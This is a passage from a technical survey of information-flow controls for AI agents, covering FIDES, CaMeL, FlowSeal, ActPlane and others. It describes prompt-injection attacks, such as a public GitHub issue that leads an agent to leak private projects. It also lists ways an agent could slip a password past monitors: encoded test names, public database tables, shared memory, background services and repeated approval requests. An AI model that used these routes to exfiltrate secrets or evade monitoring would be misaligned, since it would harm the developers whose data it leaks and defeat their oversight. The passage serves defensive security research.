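The planning model can also restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. FIDES records this restriction in the label, so a policy can release a yes-or-no answer while holding back free text. This is a sensible way to limit prompt injection, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit. It protects a password less well, because the label does not record how many answers the planning model has received. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. If a policy always releases such answers, the planning model could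 recover a random 128-bit key with 128 questions.

### What the FIDES tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacks hidden in the data that agents read. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attack attempts succeeded against a plain agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude attempts that the benchmark scored as successes but the researchers judged harmless or blocked.

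The plain agent with checks was therefore just as secure in this test, but it completed fewer tasks. The table gives completion rates measured without attacks.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, without checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

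On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the plain agent with checks, and 16 points more with the reasoning model o1. It did worse on travel tasks because the policy already let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the checks blocked few of the plain agent's tasks, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With o1, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 percent.

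These results provide little evidence about how well FIDES protects passwords. In the tests, FIDES put data into variables only when the data was less trustworthy than the conversation, never because it was confidential. A developer's own `.env` file would normally count as trusted, so FIDES in that configuration would have shown the password to the planning model. The design can hide confidential data too, but the tests did not measure how well an agent works with that data hidden. The tested version also left out the restricted answers.

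### CaMeL and later designs

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, also keeps untrusted data in variables but is stricter about planning. The model first writes a program to complete the task. A special Python interpreter then runs the program and applies the security rules (Ntousakis, 2026, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*). According to Kolluri and colleagues, the main difference from FIDES is that a plan in CaMeL cannot depend on what the tools return, while an agent in FIDES may open a variable and accept the label.

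CaMeL's approach suits a task like "send my three latest emails to a colleague", because the same tool calls work whatever the emails contain. An agent that investigates failing tests, however, has to read an error message before it can decide which file to open next. A fixed program could query a quarantined model about the output, but the developer would have to anticipate the kinds of fault. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent.

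Their own agent, Prudentia, reduces this loss by giving the planning model information about the labels and policies. Before the model opens a variable, it has to explain why it needs the contents and which tool calls will follow. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES. The researchers changed only the planning model's instructions and tools, so part of the loss from tracking evidently occurred because agents lacked information about which actions the monitor would refuse.

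*SPA* (2026) gives each step in a plan the label of any condition under which it runs, as well as the labels of its arguments. For example, if a plan contains the instruction "if the password is weak, post a warning", the warning depends on the password even though its wording is fixed. SPA checks every step of the plan this way, in program order.

### Labels on tools instead of data

Labelling every field that a tool returns takes a lot of work. Ntousakis built a simpler system, SAMOS, for tools that an agent reaches through MCP. A gateway relays every call between the agent and its tools. The developer or administrator gives each tool two confidentiality levels, one for what it reads and one for what it writes, and each is either high or low. The gateway keeps a single level for the session and updates it after each call.

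Ntousakis tests this on a known attack on GitHub's MCP server. A stranger opens an issue in a public project and asks the agent to add information about the project author's other projects to the README. The agent reads the issue, opens a private project and publishes what it finds. With SAMOS, reading the public issue gives the session a low level, and the gateway refuses the later attempt to read the private project.

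The gateway stops this attack by blocking the read that would bring private data into the context. The same rule would stop an agent that reads a harmless public bug report and then needs the private code to fix it. The attack is dangerous because a stranger's text can influence an agent with private access, but a confidentiality label records only that the text was public. Microsoft's experimental policy for the same server uses two labels and refuses a public post only if the context contains both untrusted text and private data.

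A fixed label also works poorly for a tool that can read both public and private projects. Ntousakis suggests that such a tool could return the confidentiality of each result, or that developers could split the tool in two. Neither is easy for a shell. With a fixed label, an administrator would have to mark the shell as high because it can print `.env`, so listing a folder's files would raise the session to the same level as reading the password.

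The only evidence for SAMOS is this case study, which includes no benchmark and doesn't measure how much ordinary work SAMOS blocks. Ntousakis acknowledges that people have to write the labels by hand and that two levels may be too few. *APPA* (2026) addresses the first problem with partial labels, which let an agent use tools that aren't fully labelled yet.

### FlowSeal and the check before release

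In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) accept that a label will often be too broad and add a second check when data is about to leave. Their system, FlowSeal, is for personal assistants that hold someone's emails and documents. The owner or an automated process first registers the sensitive records and who may receive them. If the agent summarizes two records, the summary inherits the restrictions of both.

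Ordinary code intercepts every tool call. It lets data go to trusted recipients and blocks data going to known bad ones. For an unknown recipient, it sends the relevant protected records and the proposed message to a separate language model, which answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This model doesn't receive the conversation, so an attacker cannot persuade it with a story told earlier in it.

The attacks in the test use persuasion instead of injected commands. In one, the attacker shares a page and asks the agent to fill in its part, which makes a disclosure look like teamwork. This attack obtained 52.2 percent of the sensitive items when the only defence was careful instructions to the agent, but 0.5 percent against FlowSeal. Across all eight attacks, leakage with FlowSeal ranged from 0 to 3.3 percent, and the agent completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks. The best of the five other defences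 completed 75.9 percent but leaked far more under the new attacks.

Shim and colleagues also disabled parts of the system one at a time, using the shared-page attack to measure leakage:

| Version of FlowSeal | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without the interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| With a check that always answers "BLOCKED" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
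| With a check that always answers "SAFE" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The third version uses only inherited restrictions to decide what to release. Its agent completed no harmless tasks, because every recipient was unknown and the simulated owners ignored requests for permission. FlowSeal is useful because a language model judges which messages are safe to release. The researchers' proof of confidentiality therefore excludes cases in which that model wrongly answers "SAFE". They report that paraphrased information is its main weakness.

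FlowSeal also reduces appropriate disclosure. In a test where the owner would have consented if asked, the agent using FlowSeal delivered only 32.7 percent of the requested items, compared with 61 to 86 percent with the other defences, mostly because it asked for consent less often.

Shim and colleagues did not compare FlowSeal with FIDES. They state that a language model performs all of FIDES's policy checks and conclude that their attacks would work on it. They are wrong about the design, because in Costa and colleagues' published algorithm, ordinary code compares the labels before each tool call. Whether the attacks would succeed depends on the policy. A policy that lets an agent send anything it decided to send in a trusted context could well fail to stop them, but one that checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the data should stop them.

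### Tool-level and kernel tracking compared

FIDES, SAMOS and FlowSeal work at the point where the harness calls a tool. There, a monitor can label a password and a port number separately, even if both came from one file. Microsoft's prototype sends such labels with MCP calls and results, so a tool can return a different label for each field. The prototype is also an experimental option in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, but only for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server.

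This precision is lost when a tool starts a program that can open any file. In Costa and colleagues' labelling rule, Read(f) is everything the tool f may read and Write(f) is everything it may change. The tool's result and everything in Write(f) get the combined label of the call, its arguments and everything in Read(f). For a tool that fetches one email, both sets are small. For a shell, Read(f) includes `.env` and Write(f) includes the whole project. Applied strictly, the rule would put {env} on every project file after the first command, even if the command only printed the date. If the developer declares smaller sets to avoid this, `send.py` can read a file outside the declared Read(f). Zheng and colleagues found that FIDES missed almost all violations hidden in other files.

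A kernel monitor records which files `send.py` actually opened, so it can replace the guesses in Read(f) and Write(f) with facts. But it gives the whole harness a single label, even though the harness holds the conversation, the hidden variables and the code that contacts the model. If the harness stores the password in a FIDES variable, the password stays hidden from the planning model, but the kernel still labels the whole harness {env}.

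Combining the two would therefore require several changes:

1. Both monitors need the same names for sources, so that the kernel's tag for `.env` means the same as the harness's.
2. When a command returns output, the kernel has to report the output's label before the harness adds it to the conversation.
3. When the harness starts a command, it has to pass on the label of the data that the command will use. The kernel would otherwise give the command every tag the harness has.
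4. Hidden values need a process of their own, so that the harness that talks to the model does not acquire their tags.

The third change is a security risk if the harness already has the tag, because the harness can start a child without the tag it would normally inherit. The kernel would have to rely on the harness to determine correctly that a package download does not contain the password. HiStar gave a similar power to a program of 110 lines, but an agent's harness is a large program that changes often and handles text from strangers. The fourth change reduces this problem. If a small separate process receives the output of `cat` and starts the tests, the harness never gets the tag and nothing has to remove it.

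No published system appears to pass data labels in both directions like this. *AgentSight* (2025) observes an agent's model traffic and system calls from the kernel, but according to Bao and colleagues it matches the two afterwards, by process ancestry, timing and similar text. Their AgentLoupe comes closest, but its labels identify prompts instead of protected sources, and it sends its records to an analyst, not back to the harness. Shim and colleagues suggest that FlowSeal's labels could in principle correspond to labels in the operating system, but they have not built this.

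### The model provider as a sink

Most coding agents use a model that runs on another company's servers, so the agent needs a network connection to take its next step. Suppose the developer applies the rule from the project files literally, so that no process with the label {env} may use the network. When the agent prints `.env`, the harness gets the label, and the kernel blocks the harness's next request to the model. The session ends at step 4 of the example above, before the agent has reported anything about the port.

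The developer can exempt the provider, as the policies in the earlier examples do. The password then leaves the machine by a permitted route, as the production passwords did in the NordLayer case. The harness resends the conversation with each request, so the password leaves more than once. Labels on the developer's machine don't control how long the provider stores the password or who can read it there. If the provider's servers also run tools for the model, such as a web search, a local monitor cannot check those calls.

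FIDES does not cover this case by default. Costa and colleagues assume that adversaries cannot observe what the agent sends to the model, and they check policies only before tool calls. This is reasonable for a study of prompt injection at a company that trusts its provider. They note that the check can also run before each request to the model. In the notation used so far, the harness may then send a conversation only if

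S(conversation) ⊆ S(provider)

With this check, the developer must decide explicitly whether the provider may receive the password. If S(provider) is empty, the agent can continue only if the password stays in a variable and anything that reads the variable runs somewhere the password may go. Costa and colleagues used the same model for planning and for quarantined questions in their tests, so with that setup a quarantined question about `.env` would still send the file to the provider. FlowSeal's check has the same problem, because it gives a language model the full text of the protected records, and Shim and colleagues ran their models through outside services. A smaller model on the developer's own machine could do either job without this leak, though probably with more mistakes.

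Another problem is that a kernel rule like the ActPlane one shown earlier exempts a network address, which identifies the provider but not the customer's account. If an attacker has an account with the same provider, `send.py` could use his key to send the report to that address, and the rule would allow it. The developer could let only the harness connect to the provider, or route the connection through a proxy that accepts only the developer's own key. Either measure would keep the password out of the attacker's account, but the provider would still receive it whenever the agent prints `.env`.

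## Too many labels, and who may remove them

Over-tainting happens when labels spread to data that holds nothing protected, so the monitor blocks harmless work. It can force a developer to exempt the model provider to keep a session running. Christodorescu and colleagues call the end state "label explosion", where every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

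If the tracker misses nothing, every file or process that contains the password in some form has the tag `env`. Tagged objects that don't contain the password are over-tainted. Their number tends to rise in a long session, because each operation on a tagged object can spread the tag to another, and only deleting the file or ending the process removes it. The password itself spreads more slowly, and the number of objects that contain it can fall. A program may read `.env` and use only the port number, overwrite the password in memory, or reduce a thousand lines of test output to the word "passed".

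### A build with one labelled file

Suppose a project's build program reads `.env` to find the application's port. It then starts a compiler, which reads twenty source files and writes twenty output files. The compiler also keeps a cache file that records what it has already compiled, so the next build can skip unchanged parts. Neither the outputs nor the cache contains the password.

| Files | Number | Label after the build | Number that contain the password |
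|---|---|---|---|
| `.env` | 1 | {env} | 1 |
| Source files | 20 | {} | 0 |
| The compiler's program file | 1 | {} | 0 |
| Cache | 1 | {env} | 0 |
| Output files | 20 | {env} | 0 |

After one build, 22 files have the tag, and one of them contains a password. The next day, the developer builds a second project, which never opens `.env` but uses the same cache. Its compiler gets the tag from the cache and passes it to all twenty of the project's outputs. Now 42 files have the tag, and still only one contains the password. If the second build needs to download a package after reading the cache, the monitor blocks the download.

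Running a separate compiler process for each source file does not reliably stop the tag from spreading if the processes share a cache. Suppose that only the k-th of the twenty processes reads `.env`, and that each process reads the cache before updating it. The k-th process and every later one then produce tagged outputs, which makes 21 − k in total, from one if the process that reads `.env` runs last to all twenty if it runs first. In either case, the next build starts with the tag already in the cache.

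The easiest fix is to move the port number into a file without a label. The build then reads no protected data, and the count falls from 22 to one. Developers should probably do this anyway, but it doesn't help the tests, which need the password.

### Tracking smaller pieces of data

A tracker can also label units of data smaller than a file or a process, such as single bytes. A byte-level tracker keeps a table, often called shadow memory, with a label for each byte of the program's data. When an instruction copies a byte, the tracker copies its label. When an instruction combines two values, the result gets the labels of both. Before the program writes bytes to a file or a connection, the tracker looks up their labels.

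If only the password's bytes in `.env` are tagged, the port number, the cache and all twenty outputs stay untagged. If a program builds the text `password=hunter2`, the first nine characters are untagged and the last seven are tagged. A tracker that keeps one tag per variable would tag the whole text, which is coarser but still much better than tagging everything the process writes.

Zheng and colleagues cite two systems that did this before anyone applied it to agents. TaintDroid, which William Enck and colleagues built for Android phones in 2010, mainly tags variables inside the interpreter that runs apps, and uses coarser tags for files and for messages between apps. Vasileios Kemerlis and colleagues designed libdft (2012) for ordinary compiled programs. It inserts tracking instructions while a program runs and tags individual bytes.

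How much tracking slows a program depends on where the tracking happens. TaintDroid does its bookkeeping in the interpreter, which already performs several steps for each instruction of an app, so it remains light enough for a phone in normal use. A tool built on libdft has to do extra work for nearly every machine instruction that moves data, which can make a program that mostly computes run several times slower. A kernel tracker adds work only when the program makes a system call.

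Both systems track data through copying and arithmetic but not through decisions. A program can compare each character of the password with the letters of the alphabet and write out the letter that matches. The written letters spell the password, but they have no tag because they come from constants in the program. TaintDroid also cannot track data inside compiled code that an app calls, and libdft's tags exist only within a single process unless someone builds a tool to carry them further.

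ActPlane tracks whole objects because this has lower overhead than tracking bytes. A byte-level tracker would also have to follow data through all the shells, compilers, interpreters and package managers in an agent's session.

Finer tracking would help little for the model's output, because no chain of copied bytes on the developer's machine connects the contents of `.env` to the model's answer. Byte-level labels could make builds and tests much more usable, but a coding agent's context would still need one label for everything in it.

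Even if tracking were perfect, somebody would still have to authorise some data flows. The tracker would correctly report that the tests are sending data derived from the password to the database, which is what the developer wants them to do.

### What a release rule has to specify

Declassification means removing a label, or releasing labelled data, with authorisation. Zhou and Zhang distinguish it from endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands classify release rules by what is released, who controls the release, where it happens, and when. The table applies these four criteria to the test suite's connection to the database.

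| Question | Intended answer | Possible leak if the rule does not answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What? | A login with the database password | A test stores the rest of `.env` in a table |
| By whom? | The developer writes the rule, and only the test program uses it | The agent adds a destination, or `send.py` uses the rule |
| Where? | The database's port at 10.0.0.5 | Another service on the same machine receives the data |
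| When? | While tests that the developer has approved are running | A program left running uses the rule later |

The ActPlane rule shown earlier meets only part of this need. It specifies the address, and the agent cannot change the rule, but any process with the label may connect there at any time and send anything. Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the same need with an agent that uses an API key to upload a container image. The agent legitimately needs the key, and the rule should allow the key to be sent only to the deployment endpoint and only for that upload.

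The hardest thing for a kernel monitor to determine is what a program will send over a connection, because the connection's address doesn't reveal it. Searching the traffic for `hunter2` wouldn't reliably identify the legitimate login either, since many databases receive a value calculated from the password instead of the password itself. A precise rule needs a component that can parse the database's protocol and distinguish a login from an instruction to store text.

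Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps to apply a permission from authority to extend it. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a report to a partner. The agent may get the partner's address from a trusted directory, but an instruction in a retrieved document to copy in Bob is a proposal for a new disclosure. The same distinction applies to a README that gives a new address for the test database. The agent may reasonably use that as a clue to why the tests fail, but the README should not be enough to authorize sending the password to the new address, because a stranger may have written it.

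The monitor has to check that an answer comes from a source with the authority to give it, as well as that it has the right format. Zhou and Zhang point out that a bare "yes" when asked whether a draft is approved for release carries very little information, yet it can decide whether confidential data leaves an organisation.

Time matters because revoking a permission blocks later connections but can't undo a disclosure. Once someone has received a password, the only remedy is to change it. Zhou and Zhang also recommend reassessing a permission when a tool's behaviour changes, even if its name and arguments stay the same. A test suite that a coding agent edits all day is one such tool.

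### When the agent shapes what leaves

Suppose a developer writes a small program to release test results. The program is allowed to remove the `env` tag, and it publishes the names of failed tests. This seems harmless, since test names are ordinary text written before the run.

But the agent can edit the tests, so after reading `.env` it can name a test `test_hunter2` and make it fail. The release program then publishes the password while working exactly as its author intended. The author should have asked who could influence test names after learning the password, rather than whether the names were confidential.

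A rule that the agent can trigger but not change may be just as dangerous as one it can change. If a rule exempts the test suite's connection to the database, the agent can edit a test so that it saves `/tmp/report.txt` in a table whose contents the web application displays publicly. When the agent runs the test suite, the monitor allows the connection and the application displays the report. A monitor that runs only on the developer's machine can't stop the report after allowing that connection.

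Zhou and Zhang state a general condition that this exemption violates. In simplified notation, it is

effects(controls) ⊆ allowed(policy)

Installed controls can allow more than the approved policy permits. For example, a developer approves a login for testing, but the control permits any traffic to one address, including traffic that stores a report. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a permission to send one summary to Alice, which becomes a general permission to send mail when a system translates it into a credential. A mail service can validate that credential correctly and still deliver the wrong message to the wrong person.

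Robust declassification means releasing data in a way that an attacker cannot influence. The trusted-action policy of Kolluri and colleagues is an example. It stops planted text from influencing the decision to send data, but it does not prevent carelessness in that decision.

For secrets, a stricter rule seems better. The release program should accept nothing that the agent wrote or chose after reading `.env`. For example, it could take the test names from a list that the developer approved beforehand and report only which tests failed. The agent could still leak data by choosing which tests fail. With twenty tests, each passing or failing, one summary can carry up to 20 bits, so leaking a 128-bit key would take at least seven runs. That is still much better than letting the agent publish the key in one line, and it should be enough to protect against carelessness.

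### How ActPlane clears labels

ActPlane ties the right to clear labels to its hierarchy of policy domains. According to Zheng and colleagues, whoever wrote a rule may disable it and clear its labels in the domain where they wrote it and in the domains below, but nobody may clear safety labels inherited from a higher authority. In the running example, the developer loads the rule for `.env` before the agent starts, so the agent cannot clear the label from the report by declaring the report harmless. The agent can still clear labels that it introduced itself, such as those that track which files need new tests.

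In the same passage, the paper states that "spawning a fresh subprocess clears inherited labels", and offers this as a practical remedy for over-tainting. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own list of operations that pass labels on, which includes fork and exec. It is also hard to reconcile with the README by Zheng and colleagues, which describes a rule that covers everything descended from the agent, "however many hops" away.

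Suppose the harness has the label `ENV` and starts `send.py`. If the label passes through the fork, the script cannot contact an outside host. If a fresh subprocess starts without it, the script can, and so can any other program the agent starts. There are at least three ways to read the claim:

- **Every new process starts clean.** This would make labels useless against an agent, since an agent works by starting processes. It also fits poorly with the published tests, in which ActPlane caught forbidden actions inside subprocesses because a label had followed them there.
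- **A process counts as fresh only if something outside the labelled process tree starts it.** An unlabelled supervisor could do this, and the ordinary propagation rules would then give the process an empty label without anybody clearing anything. The developer's restart of the agent in the running example works the same way.
- **A subprocess in a new policy domain loses only the labels that the agent may clear.** This agrees with the ban on clearing safety labels. It also agrees with the paper's account of the kernel checker, which stores a record of the labels each domain inherited and rejects any change that would remove one.

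Either of the last two readings would be safe, but neither would do much to help the agent get rid of the `ENV` label. A process started by an unlabelled supervisor must receive nothing from the old session, because a command-line argument or an environment variable could carry the password. If the process reads the agent's notes to continue the work, it gets the label again. Under the last reading, the agent can clear only its own workflow labels, which would not unblock its web search.

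The paper and the README leave unclear which of these the code implements, so it is too early to call the statement a security hole. A developer who relies on ActPlane can test this by having a process read `.env` and then start a child that opens no files and tries to connect to a forbidden address. The developer can then repeat the test with a child in a new domain. If either connection succeeds, an agent can get rid of the label by starting a program.

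There is also no evidence yet on how well people or agents write release rules in ActPlane. Its language supports declassification and endorsement, but none of the 607 rules that Zheng and colleagues had translated uses either. They expected this, because these features address over-tainting in long-running sessions, which their dataset did not cover. For protecting a secret through a working day, these features are the part of ActPlane that most needs testing.

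### What flow rules cost in tasks and approvals

When neither finer tracking nor a release rule resolves a refusal, the agent has to find another route, ask a person or give up. Kolluri and colleagues measured how often agents needed a person on the AgentDojo benchmark. In a given run, let v be the number of tool calls that the policy does not permit without approval. They report two measures:

approval load = the sum of v over all tasks the agent completed

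TCR@k = the share of all tasks completed with v ≤ k

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent finishes on its own, and TCR@k with no limit on k is the ordinary completion rate. The table gives averages over five repetitions with OpenAI's o3-mini. The approval load for Prudentia is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

| Agent | Completed without approval | Approval load |
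|---|---|---|
| Plain, with approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Plain, with labels and approval only for calls that fail a check | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Labels reduced the number of approvals by about a third even for the plain agent, at the same overall completion rate, because the system can skip asking for approval when a check shows that a call is permitted. Hiding untrusted data in variables, as FIDES does, reduced approvals more.

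Kolluri and colleagues use this to argue that earlier studies exaggerated the drawbacks of flow rules. Those studies compared a protected agent that could not ask for approval with an unprotected one that effectively had approval for everything. The argument is convincing for products that ask before every consequential action, but weaker where developers have turned off approval requests, because their alternative to flow rules is an agent that never stops to ask.

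Prudentia's main addition is to tell the planning model about labels and policies. This reduced approvals most clearly with the newer o4-mini, where Prudentia's load was 19.2 and FIDES's was 36.8. With unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 percent compared with 75.7 percent. If the runs covered all 97 tasks in the benchmark, Prudentia needed about one approval for every four completed tasks and FIDES needed about one for every two.

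In a second benchmark, WASP, agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites that contain planted instructions. The plain agent needed an average of 1 to 3.65 approvals per task, depending on the model and the site, and attackers diverted it in 15 to 61 percent of cases. Prudentia needed no approvals and resisted every attack. But the benchmark has only two legitimate tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read what strangers wrote. One cannot expect the same result from an agent that has to read an error message before choosing its next step.

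Prudentia avoids some approval requests by letting the user endorse a piece of data once. In one example, an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten without asking for approval each time. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users declassify secrets in the same way, but decided to require approval of individual calls because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

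That decision seems right. A mistaken endorsement lets a stranger's text steer the agent, but the user can still stop what follows. A blanket declassification of a conversation that contains the database password would let the agent repeat its web search, but also let it post the password. The drawback is that after an agent has read `.env`, each web search may need its own approval.

### Asking a person to approve a release

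Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval in runs without an attack, and assumed that a person would say yes rather than having anyone answer the prompts. They also left out tasks that the agent failed. In most of those, the agent kept attempting actions that the policy had refused, and they argue that a user would soon notice and stop it. Even if they are right, the user would first have to see some of those prompts, so the approval load understates the number of interruptions in real use.

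The number of prompts matters because people stop reading them when they appear too often. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and cite earlier research on it. It is particularly likely when labels have spread too far. In the session from the previous section, the agent read `.env` and then tried to search the web, request a package and post the word "Fixed". None of these requests contained the password, but all three had the tag. If the monitor asked the developer instead of refusing, it would warn three times that the data derives from `.env`, and the developer would be right to approve each request. A fourth request, to upload the report, would come with the same warning.

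A persistent agent can also ask again. Suppose a tired developer wrongly approves a harmful request 5 percent of the time, independently of earlier requests. The chance that at least one of n harmful requests gets through is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This probability exceeds one half at the fourteenth request. The 5 percent is an assumption, and a developer who recognises one attack will probably end the session. But the calculation shows why a monitor should limit repeated requests instead of treating each one as new.

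In Prudentia, a fixed policy check decides when to prompt the person, so planted text cannot make the system skip the prompt, but an attacker may still influence what the person sees. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on real products and marked human weakness as a factor in two, one of them against ChatGPT's browser agent. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that a prompt should show the data's labels and where it came from, since attackers cannot alter those. This is essential for secrets, because a developer who sees `aHVudGVyMg==` in an outgoing message cannot recognise the encoded password by eye.

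Zhou and Zhang propose asking users fewer and better questions. Several tool calls often carry out one decision, so a system could group them into a single request with clear limits and reuse the approval while its conditions hold. The prompt should also state what additional access it would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. As described earlier, Claude Code's option to stop asking about a command has saved passwords in settings files, so a reusable approval should refer to an operation and a destination without storing the secret.

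Approval prompts suit releases that are rare and that a person can judge from the prompt, such as sending one named file to one named recipient. The database connection, however, opens every time the tests run, perhaps dozens of times a day, and the developer cannot tell from a prompt what a changed test will send. It is better for the developer to authorise the connection once with a narrow standing rule, provided that the agent cannot edit the test program that uses the rule.

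## Flows that a tracker misses

Release rules and approval prompts take effect only if the monitor recognises that labelled data is about to leave. It fails to recognise this if the data moved through an operation it did not observe, or if information left without anyone copying the data. These missed flows fall into four classes:

- An unhooked path copies data between processes or files on the same machine without triggering any of the monitor's hooks.
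- An off-machine flow takes labelled data to another computer that has no record of the label.
- An implicit flow conveys information through which action a program took, without a copy of the protected data.
- A covert channel conveys information through something not meant to carry it, such as timing or the use of a shared resource.

Engineers can close unhooked paths and off-machine flows one at a time, because these flows copy data and a label could in principle follow the copy. Implicit flows and covert channels are harder to close because there is no copy to label.

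### Paths with no hook

Zheng and colleagues guarantee that ActPlane checks every event delivered to a configured hook, but not that it checks every flow. An agent with its own Git client can avoid a rule that matches the command `git`, but the client still has to write and connect, and those operations reach the hooks. A rule for secrets should therefore match the operation that moves the data rather than a program's name.

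Two processes can exchange data through shared memory without making a system call for each transfer. A monitor can observe the request to the kernel that sets up the shared region, but afterwards one process writes to the region and the other reads from it with ordinary processor instructions, so no system-call hook runs. A tracker can handle this safely by treating the two processes as one for as long as they share the region, so that a tag on either applies to both. This over-taints programs that split their work among many processes with shared memory, even if the region never holds a secret.

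An agent can also leak data through a background service. Suppose a service on the developer's machine builds and uploads packages, and the agent asks it to include `/tmp/report.txt`. The service reads the file and makes the connection itself. It started long before the agent, so it is not the agent's child. ActPlane enforces its rules on the agent's process tree, so the upload can fall outside them, much like the service-side failures in ActPlane's safety test.

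A machine-wide tracker would tag the service `env` when the service read the report, and the monitor would refuse the upload. But the service would keep the tag and could no longer upload anyone else's packages, unless its developers separated the data of different requests, as the Asbestos team did for their web server.

It is hard to be sure that a list of hooks is complete, so it matters how a tracker labels data that arrives by an unknown path. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Amazon and a planned extension that would limit how much information an agent can pass on. In the extension, data that arrives by a route no rule covers gets the most restrictive label instead of an empty one. A new tool is covered as soon as someone registers it, because the harness does the accounting, not the tool's author. This is a better default for secrets, but it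 depends on every tool using a known set of interfaces. Even the existing harness's proofs about processes and network access don't cover its unrestricted shell.

### A labelled file on another machine

In the session described earlier, the corrected README got the tag `env`. To push it, the developer has to allow tagged data into the company's private repository. Suppose the agent has also saved its report in the project's `docs` folder. Git transfers the files' names and contents, but the labels stay in the kernel on the developer's machine.

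An automated job on another machine then fetches the project and publishes the `docs` folder as a public website, which exposes the password in the report. This can happen even if that machine runs the same monitor with the same policy and both monitors enforce their rules correctly, because the policy labels files named `.env` and the report has a different name.

A tracker can lose labels between sessions. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent*, an agent stores a confidential forecast in its long-term memory and retrieves it days later for a report. If the tracker keeps labels only while a session runs, the forecast comes back unlabelled. NeuroTaint, the paper's auditing tool, avoids this by saving the labels with the stored text.

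To carry labels between machines, a system has to meet several requirements:

1. Both machines need the same name for each tag.
2. Everything in between, including the repository host, has to keep the label attached to the right data.
3. The sender has to establish that the receiving machine enforces labels, since otherwise the label is only a comment.
4. The receiver has to verify that anyone who removes a tag has the authority to do so.

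DStar, published in 2008 by Nickolai Zeldovich, Silas Boyd-Wickizer and David Mazières, is an early design for tracking labelled data across machines. Each machine runs a program called an exporter, which handles labelled messages and translates between local and shared labels. The name of a shared tag includes the public key of the exporter that created it, so other machines can verify signed statements about who may handle data with that tag.

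According to *Secure Information Flow Connections* (2020), DStar lets two processes send messages to each other only if each one's label fits within the other's, apart from tags they are authorised to remove. If neither may remove any tags, their labels must be equal. Fetching a project requires a request and a reply, so the publishing job would need the label {env} before it contacted the repository. That label would stop it from publishing the report, but also from publishing the corrected README. The paper also notes that DStar can compare labels only as sets of tags, so it cannot fully express the labels of Fabric, a system for machines that do not trust each other.

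Eisenach and colleagues propose attaching the record to a hash of the file's contents (a short value calculated from its bytes) instead of to the file's path. When an agent reads the file, the harness recalculates the hash. If the hash matches a record, the recorded limit applies; otherwise, the file gets the most restrictive label. An attacker therefore gains nothing by swapping the file's contents. The idea suits Git, which already identifies contents by their hash. However, a job that compresses or compiles the file produces new bytes, so it would have to create a new record.

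Git has no standard place for a security label, so most developers today cannot rely on a tracker to follow a password after it is pushed. They should treat the push as disclosing the password, and decide beforehand whether it may go everywhere the repository's jobs send data.

### A branch on a secret bit

The textbook example of an implicit flow takes three lines. Here `secret` is a single protected bit:

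```
copy = 0
if secret == 1:
    copy = 1
```

At the end, `copy` has the same value as `secret`. But the values assigned to `copy` are constants, as in the program that writes out matching letters, so a tracker that follows copies leaves `copy` unlabelled.

A more careful tracker could label every assignment that runs inside a branch on protected data. The table shows why this also falls short.

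| Value of `secret` | Final value of `copy` | Label if the tracker follows copies | Label if it also marks assignments inside the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | {} | {} |
| 1 | 1 | {} | {env} |

Suppose a variable starts at 0 and a program changes it only if a secret is not 0. If the secret is 0, the assignment never runs, so the tracker doesn't label the variable. Its value still reveals the secret to anyone who has read the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) traces this problem to work by Fenton that Denning later adapted. The paper also reports the problem in CaMeL, whose interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch it runs.

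Static analysis closes this gap by examining the code before it runs. It can account for both branches, so it gives `copy` the label of `secret` whichever one runs. Dorothy and Peter Denning published such a method in 1977. It is deliberately conservative and would label `copy` even if both branches assigned it the same value.

### Why static analysis does not cover a model's choices

When a language model decides whether to run the tests or edit the README, no program text lists the options and the condition for each. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect writes many programs as it works. Treating the model as one branch that depends on everything in its context means labelling everything it does afterwards, which is the same conservative rule.

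Static analysis can examine the scripts an agent writes, but if the model wrote a script after reading a password, any constant in the script may depend on that password. The analysis is more useful when the model writes its whole plan before any secret enters its context, as in CaMeL.

The conservative rule covers implicit flows through the model if the monitor refuses every visible action after the agent has read a secret. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, so FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which restricts direct flows of data. Someone who can observe the sequence of tool calls may still learn something from the agent's decisions. This compromise is reasonable for an assistant that handles emails, but a sequence of decisions can reveal a whole key.

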